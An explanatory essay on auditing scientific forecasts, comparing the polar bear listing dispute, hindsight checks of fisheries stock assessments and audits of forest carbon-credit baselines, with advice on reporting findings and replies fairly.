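In 2007 the US Fish and Wildlife Service was deciding whether to list the polar bear as threatened under the Endangered Species Act. The case for listing depended largely on forecasts in nine reports from the US Geological Survey (USGS), a government science agency. In one, Steven Amstrup and two colleagues forecast the loss of about two thirds of the world's polar bears by mid-century. In another, Christine Hunter and colleagues forecast the population of the southern Beaufort Sea, off northern Alaska. Her team combined birth and death rates with projected sea ice and ran some 10,000 simulations, according to Woods Hole Oceanographic Institution's *Polar Bear-Climate Connection Supported by New Study* (2009). The reports assumed a single middle-of-the-road path for greenhouse gas emissions, so their forecasts were, strictly speaking, projections.

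People built both forecasts by hand. Amstrup's team used two models. The simpler one assumed that the number of bears would shrink in proportion to their sea ice habitat. The other was a Bayesian network, a diagram of causes connected by links that each have probabilities. A single polar bear expert supplied those probabilities. For each of four Arctic regions, the network gave the probabilities of five outcomes, from a larger population to extinction.

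Alaska opposed the listing and hired consultants in late September 2007, while the Fish and Wildlife Service was taking public comments on the reports. Armstrong, Green and Soon published the resulting audit as *Polar Bear Population Forecasts* (2008). They disclosed that Alaska had paid them $9,998 for the initial assessment and said that nobody had funded their later work on the paper. Armstrong was a marketing professor who had led a project to compile principles of good forecasting, Green worked on business and economic forecasting, and Soon was a physicist.

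The auditors worked from the published reports. They asked the forecasters to supply missing data and comment on the audit's ratings. The forecasters refused and suggested that the journal could use them as referees instead.

Armstrong's project had produced 140 principles, drawn from research in fields such as economics, medicine and weather forecasting. The auditors rated each report against every principle they considered relevant, on a scale from −2 (contravened) to +2 (properly applied). They rated independently, then settled their differences in up to three rounds.

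| Rating | Arctic-wide report | Southern Beaufort Sea report |
|---|---|---|
| Clearly contravened | 41 | 61 |
| Apparently contravened | 32 | 19 |
| Too little information to rate | 26 | 15 |
| Properly applied | 17 | 10 |
| Total relevant principles | 116 | 105 |

The auditors concluded that the two reports had properly applied only 15 and 10 percent of the relevant principles, and called the forecasts "unscientific and inconsequential to decision makers". The totals behind those percentages include principles that the auditors could not rate because information was missing. Without those principles, the shares are 19 and 11 percent.

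The score is poor evidence about accuracy, because the auditors did not show that wildlife forecasts turn out better when they follow more of the principles. It also gives a trivial lapse the same weight as a fatal one. The auditors published every rating, so readers can see how they reached some of the doubtful ones. They marked all nine reports down for a lack of independence from politics, citing a page header that described the work as supporting the "Polar Bear Listing Decision". They also marked the Arctic-wide report down because its writers had not obtained decision makers' agreement on methods, but forecasters who sought that agreement would risk losing their independence from politics. The same report lost marks for having no cost-benefit analysis, although the Act requires officials to base listing decisions solely on scientific and commercial data.

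Some of the auditors' specific criticisms were better. They objected that the Bayesian network relied on one expert's judgement, and that Hunter's team had estimated the link between sea ice and survival from only five years of data. They also pointed out that the simpler Arctic-wide model predicted a decline of 17 percent by 2050, or 22 percent with the least sea ice, and said they could not see clearly how the network's probabilities led to the loss of two thirds.

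The auditors recommended assuming no long-term trend in bear numbers, citing studies in which a no-change forecast was typically the most accurate for hundreds of economic series. The forecasts in those studies extended up to five years ahead, while the bear forecasts extended 45 to 100 years. The bear forecasters also had a physical reason to expect the bears' habitat to shrink.

### The forecasters' reply, and the bears since

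The forecasters, Amstrup, Caswell and colleagues, replied in the same journal with *Rebuttal of "Polar Bear Population Forecasts"* (2009), arguing that every claim in the audit was mistaken or misleading. They defended the use of climate models, said that the USGS had been strictly independent of the listing decision, and attributed many of the alleged failures to the auditors' misconceptions about bears, the Arctic or statistics. They also called the principles too ambiguous and subjective to be a basis for auditing science. "Anyone can claim to have a set of principles," they wrote, as quoted in *Bear necessities*, a post on the blog Hot Topic that sides with them.

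The criticism that the network relied on a single expert held up, at least in part. Members of the public had made the same objection, and *United States Fish and Wildlife Service responses to comments on USGS reports* (2008) called the network an "alpha prototype" that needed input from more experts. It advised readers to rely on the general direction and size of the projected changes rather than on the exact probabilities. In its defence, the agency said that four outside scientists had reviewed the report and that all the USGS models projected change in the same direction.

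The agency also attributed the gap between 17 percent and two thirds to what each model included. The simpler model used average annual ice and ignored the seasons, while the network included other pressures on bears and the longer ice-free summers, when they lose access to seals. That explains why the results differ, but not how the team turned probabilities for four regions into a single worldwide loss.

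The government listed the polar bear on 15 May 2008, before the audit appeared in the journal. The rebuttal came out online in April 2009, nearly a year after the decision. If the forecasters had answered the auditors' questions in November 2007, officials could have read both sides before deciding.

Nobody can yet say who was right about the bears, because the earliest date in the forecasts is 2045. Amstrup (2011) wrote that declines in sea ice had been associated with thinner bears, fewer cubs, lower survival and smaller populations in parts of their range. This is consistent with the forecasts, but Amstrup was the lead forecaster, and four of the five studies he cites appeared before the audit, so the forecasters already had most of this evidence.

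An auditor can test the model before 2045 by checking it against past years. The auditors named three years, 1987, 1993 and 1998, in which the southern Beaufort Sea had more than 150 days without ice and the bears showed no apparent harm. They could have calculated how far survival should have dropped in those years under Hunter's model, then checked whether the records were good enough to show such a drop. If the records were good enough and survival had stayed high, the forecasters would have had to explain a specific error.

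### Checking fish stocks with hindsight

Fisheries scientists can't count all the fish in a stock, so they estimate its biomass, or total weight, with a model that combines catches, surveys and assumptions about growth and death. Officials use the estimate to set catch limits. These stock assessments estimate present and recent biomass rather than forecast it, but an error in one carries over into any forecast that starts from it. The models are mostly process-based and can have more than 40 parameters and settings.

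In *Stock assessment models overstate sustainability of the world's fisheries*, Edgar, Bates and colleagues (2024) checked earlier stock assessments against later ones, using 986 published assessments of 230 stocks. They released their data and code, and reported no external funding and no competing interests. Two of the team were marine fellows of Pew Charitable Trusts, which publicised the results and disclosed the fellowships in *Bias in Fisheries Models Could Be Driving Overfishing* (2025).

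The method relies on the fact that a new assessment also re-estimates past years. Suppose an assessment made in 2014 put a stock at 60,000 tonnes, and one made in 2020, with more data, put the 2014 stock at 40,000. The ratio is

older estimate / latest estimate for the same year = 60,000 / 40,000 = 1.5

so the older assessment was 50 percent too high by the later standard. The researchers calculated this for 756 older assessments and averaged the logarithms of the ratios, so that a doubling and a halving cancel out. They measured each stock relative to its largest historical size.

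On average, the older assessments were 11.5 percent too high. They overestimated 152 of the 230 stocks and underestimated 77. About 17 percent of the assessments were more than 1.5 times the latest figure, and 8.5 percent were more than double it.

The errors were concentrated in the final year of each assessment and were much larger for overfished stocks, which the researchers defined as those below 40 percent of their largest size. If a stock has stayed at 40,000 tonnes and the model gets every year right except the last, which it puts at 50,000, officials will see a recovery that never happened. The team called these "phantom recoveries". They applied each stock's past error to its latest assessment and estimated that 24 stocks, rather than 13, had fallen below a tenth of their largest size.

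Froese and Pauly (2024), in *Taking stock of global fisheries*, a commentary in the same journal, agreed that current models overestimate how productive fish stocks are and how fast they recover. The commentary is not a reply from the people whose work the audit criticised, and Froese had already led a study that Edgar's team cites for a similar conclusion. The team also thanks Richard Methot, who co-wrote the paper describing a widely used assessment program, for his comments, but that doesn't mean he agreed.

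One objection an assessment scientist could make is that the latest assessment is also an estimate. Edgar and colleagues acknowledge that nobody observes the true biomass, and argue only that later estimates should be better on average because they use more data. If the old and new models both assume too low a rate of natural death, comparing them can't detect the error they share.

The other objection, a statistical one, is that the team classed stocks as overfished or sustainable by their latest estimates, which can create the pattern they found. Suppose every stock is really at 40 percent of its largest size, and every assessment, old or new, is unbiased, with an equal chance of putting the stock at 30 or 50 percent. The older estimates will average 40 percent whatever the latest estimate is, so they will seem a third too high for stocks whose latest estimate is 30 percent and a fifth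 too low for stocks whose latest estimate is 50 percent.

The real results are similar. With 14 years of hindsight, the older estimates were about twice the latest ones for collapsed stocks and about a fifth below them for sustainable stocks. The sorting effect could also grow with time, because assessments made close together share most of their data and therefore most of their errors. The results changed little when the researchers classed stocks by their status five years earlier, but this change in method would not remove the problem if that status came from the same latest assessments.

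The overestimate of 11.5 percent covers all the stocks together, so sorting can't explain it. This makes it more reliable than the estimate of 24 collapsed stocks. The team could test the other findings by sorting the stocks with data independent of both assessments, such as research surveys at sea.

### Predicted deforestation behind carbon credits

Developers of some forest conservation projects sell carbon credits, each for a tonne of carbon dioxide that they say the project kept out of the atmosphere. To calculate the number of credits, they predict how much forest people would have cleared without the project, then subtract the amount actually cleared. This prediction, called the baseline, describes a scenario that never happens, because the project goes ahead. Many developers set the baseline by extending past averages or trends, without machine learning, and typically kept it fixed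 for ten years.

West, Wunder and colleagues, who worked at universities and forest research institutes, audited 27 such projects in six countries in *Action needed to make carbon offsets from tropical forest conservation work* (2023). They used the developers' public documents and a global satellite map of forest loss. The audit appeared in *Science* in August 2023 after a preprint in January, and the figures for its results reported here come from the preprint.

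To estimate what would have happened without each project, they built a "synthetic control", a weighted average of places elsewhere in the same country:

C(t) = Σⱼ wⱼ · Dⱼ(t)

Here Dⱼ(t) is the clearing in control area j up to year t. The weights wⱼ are chosen so that C follows the clearing in the project area as closely as possible in the years before the project began. Any later gap between the two is the project's estimated effect.

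Suppose people cleared 150 hectares in a project area and 200 in its synthetic control, so the project prevented 50 hectares of clearing. If the developer's baseline was 500 hectares, the developer claimed credit for 350, seven times what the project prevented.

The researchers dropped five of 31 sites because of poor matches. Of the remaining 26, only six showed some evidence of less clearing than their controls. Eighteen projects had published enough about their baselines for the team to calculate credits. Their developers had predicted up to 89 million credits by 2020, but the controls supported only 5.5 million of these, or about 6 percent. Buyers had already used at least 14.6 million credits to offset their own emissions.

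### The rebuttal of the carbon audit

In *Serious errors impair an assessment of forest carbon projects*, Mitchard, Carstairs and colleagues (2023) asked for the published audit to be retracted or heavily revised. Five of them worked for Space Intelligence, a company that provides data for such projects, and another was an unpaid adviser to Verra's Verified Carbon Standard, which certified the projects. They disclosed both interests. They could repeat much of the audit's analysis because West's team had published the data.

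Their first objection concerned the satellite map, which is itself a product of machine learning, made with decision trees fitted to satellite images. Suppose the map detects a share R₁ of real clearing and wrongly marks a share R₂ of standing forest as cleared. For a site of area A where people cleared D hectares, the map shows

R₂ · (A − D) + R₁ · D

If the project and its control have the same area and the same error rates, the false alarms largely cancel, and

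measured difference = (R₁ − R₂) · true difference

In wet tropical forest, the map's makers estimated R₁ at 0.83 and R₂ at 0.002, so a true difference of 50 hectares would appear as about 41. In drier parts of Africa, another study implies rates of 0.19 and 0.08, so the same difference would appear as 5.5 hectares, and an effective project could look like a failure.

This is a serious problem, and it would apply to anyone who audits a forecast with a map without checking the map's errors in that region. But the rebuttal also makes a slip in suggesting that West's team could have corrected the wet-forest figures by raising them 17 percent. Undoing a 17 percent understatement takes an increase of about 21 percent. Scaling also can't turn an estimated effect of zero into a positive one, and ten of the 17 projects remain at zero in the rebuttal's own table of corrected credits.

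The second objection was that many controls were poor matches. For a project in dense rainforest in the Democratic Republic of the Congo, three of the four control areas were mostly savanna. The project's purpose was to stop logging under a concession that covered the whole project area but none of the controls. West's team also left out distance to roads, which one review ranks as the most important driver of deforestation risk.

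West's team tested each control on years before the project began and accepted it if the final gap between control and project was under 0.5 percent of the project's area. Mitchard and colleagues showed that this threshold is lenient. One Tanzanian project area had lost only about 7 hectares of forest by the end of the test period, yet when they repeated the analysis, its control was off by 261 hectares and still passed.

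They then applied two stricter tests, and 24 of 30 sites failed at least one. But they chose the 20 percent limit for one of these tests after seeing the results, because it seemed to keep only the sites where the match looked good to them. The Congolese site with the savanna controls also passes both stricter tests under the standard method, so a control can match a project's past closely and still predict its future poorly.

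The rebuttal's best evidence of unreliability came from dropping the preference West's team had given to control areas with similar amounts of clearing nearby. The results then reversed for seven projects. One Colombian project went from 7,000 hectares less clearing than its control to 2,500 hectares more.

The third objection was about arithmetic. West's team had compared the supported credits with the 89 million that developers predicted, rather than the 65 million that the projects had issued. The team had also included clearing from before the projects began in the baselines, which made each hectare saved appear worth too few credits. Correcting both errors raises the supported share from 6.1 to 9.8 percent.

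Only the second correction applies to an audit of the forecasts. The developers predicted 89 million credits, so that is the right total for judging their predictions, and the supported share rises to about 7.2 percent. The 65 million figure is for judging the credits that buyers could get. Because the two totals measure different things, the gap between them doesn't mean that either team miscounted.

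The rebuttal gives good reason not to trust 6 percent as a precise figure, and its writers are right that 24 projects from selected countries can't represent every such project. But it gives no evidence that the original baselines were accurate. Its writers recommend comparing small patches of forest instead of whole project areas, and cite a 2022 study by Guizar-Coutiño and colleagues as an example. According to West and colleagues, that study found that people cleared 0.2 percent of the forest per year in project areas and 0.4 percent in matched areas. So projects may have prevented a good deal of clearing on average, but West's team argues that this was still substantially less than developers claimed.

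### Which findings survived

None of these disputes ended with either side publicly persuaded. The findings that held up best were narrow, and others could check them without accepting the auditor's whole approach. The Fish and Wildlife Service could agree that a network relied on one expert while rejecting the argument for doing nothing. Mitchard's team could recalculate the share of supported credits and publish a different number. In contrast, the bear forecasters had nothing to correct in response to a score of 15 percent against 116 principles, and they attacked the principles.

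The auditors' comparisons were also forecasts of a kind. West's team used synthetic controls to predict what would have happened without the projects, and Edgar's latest assessments were estimates that later ones may overturn. An auditor who replaces the builders' assumption with her own should test hers just as hard and report how much the result changes under reasonable alternatives. Mitchard's team reversed seven results by removing one filter, and West's team could have run that test first.

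It also helps to keep the builders' error separate from its cause. West's team suggested that developers might have misjudged the future, been stuck with old baselines, or inflated their predictions to sell more credits. Any of these could explain a gap between prediction and outcome. If an auditor writes "inflated" when she has only measured "too high", the builders can easily respond by defending their honesty, and they may not address the measured error.

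### Writing a finding that builders can answer

A useful finding is specific enough that the model's builders could disprove it if it were wrong. Suppose the auditor of the pond model surveys 60 ponds, chosen at random from those the model gave a less than 20 percent probability of having newts, and finds newts in 21. Her report should contain the following.

| What to report | Pond example |
|---|---|
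| The claim and the model version | Version 3 gives each of these ponds a probability below 20 percent of having newts this year |
| The decision it affects | Planners allow building around ponds below 20 percent |
| Material received and refused | Archived forecasts and inputs received, training records refused |
| The test, and when she fixed its rules | Three visits to each pond, with the protocol dated before the first visit |
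| The result and its uncertainty | Newts in 21 of 60 ponds, when the model implies fewer than 12 on average |
| What it does not establish | Why the model is too low, or how accurate it is for other ponds |
| What would change her conclusion | Evidence that these ponds had changed since the builders recorded the inputs |
| Interests | Who paid her, who chose the test and what she stands to gain |

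If every pond had a 20 percent chance of newts and the ponds were independent, she would find newts in 21 or more only about once in 200 such surveys. She should also publish the results pond by pond, with blurred locations if necessary, so the builders can look for mistakes.

Suppose the builders reply that landowners had restored six of the 21 ponds since the forecast. This is a reasonable point, but if they remove those six, they also have to remove any restored ponds where no newts turned up. If landowners restored ten of the 60 ponds in all, 50 remain, and 15 of these (30 percent) have newts. A result at least that high would now occur by chance about 6 percent of the time, so the auditor should say that the evidence has become weaker. The builders should say what the restored ponds mean for 2030, since landowners may restore more ponds.

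A good reply deals with each finding separately. The builders accept it, correct it or dispute it with evidence, then state whether the forecast changes and by how much. They should also say whether the planners' decision would stay the same. Saying that the model is peer-reviewed or remarking on the auditor's employer doesn't answer the survey.

Before publishing, an auditor should send the forecast's builders a draft with a deadline for replying. They may find a wrong unit or an outdated file in a day. The polar bear auditors did this properly, and the forecasters would have served the public better by answering. If the builders don't reply, the auditor can publish with a note that she asked, but she should not treat their silence as an admission.

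### Telling fair criticism from delay

Every forecast has flaws, so anyone who wants to postpone a decision can commission an audit and find some. An audit's funding and timing are reasons to examine it closely, but they don't determine whether its findings are right. Alaska paid for the first version of the polar bear audit, and INFORMS, the journal's publisher, disclosed that the work began at the state's request, but the Bayesian network did depend on one expert. Mitchard's team had commercial ties to forest projects, but its arithmetic can still be checked.

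A reader can learn more by asking what would follow if the criticism were correct. Planners should reconsider the threshold if surveyors find newts at a third of the ponds that the model rated as nearly empty, but they may have no reason to change anything if the builders failed to rate alternative methods before choosing one.

She can also check whether the critic holds the alternative to the same standard. Postponing a decision usually means acting as if some other forecast were true. The polar bear auditors demanded validated methods from the USGS but supported their own forecast of no long-term trend with economic series that covered much shorter periods. They also wanted forecasters to apply every relevant principle properly or give evidence that it didn't apply. There were more than a hundred principles, some of them in tension, so hardly any wildlife forecast could meet that condition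 before a decision was due.

An auditor's conclusion should go no further than the findings support. If a forecast rests on five years of data, a critic can reasonably conclude that it needs a much wider range of uncertainty. The polar bear auditors went further and concluded from such gaps that the forecasts were of no value to decision makers. Edgar and colleagues found errors in both directions and recommended lower catch quotas to allow for them, so officials could act on the criticism without waiting for a better model.

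In a statement reposted in Climate Change Psychology's *Steven C. Amstrup, USGS, rebutts Armstrong et al. in Interfaces* (2009), Amstrup accused the auditors of distracting from policy debate and noted that Armstrong had testified before Congress. Nobody can establish the auditors' motives from their paper alone. On these tests, the paper's specific criticisms of the data and the single expert were fair, but its overall score and its demand for full compliance were in effect an argument for delay.

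Different sides gain from delay in different cases. A delay would have left the polar bear unprotected for longer. At the newt ponds, a delay would hold up the houses, so an objector might keep asking for one more test. Builders can also exploit delay, by withholding the data and then complaining that the audit came too late.

Planners can limit both tactics by publishing the disclosure file early and setting dates for the audit, the reply and the decision. If a finding is still in dispute on the last date, planners can still decide the parts it doesn't affect. For example, they could allow building around the undisputed ponds and send surveyors to the others in the next breeding season.
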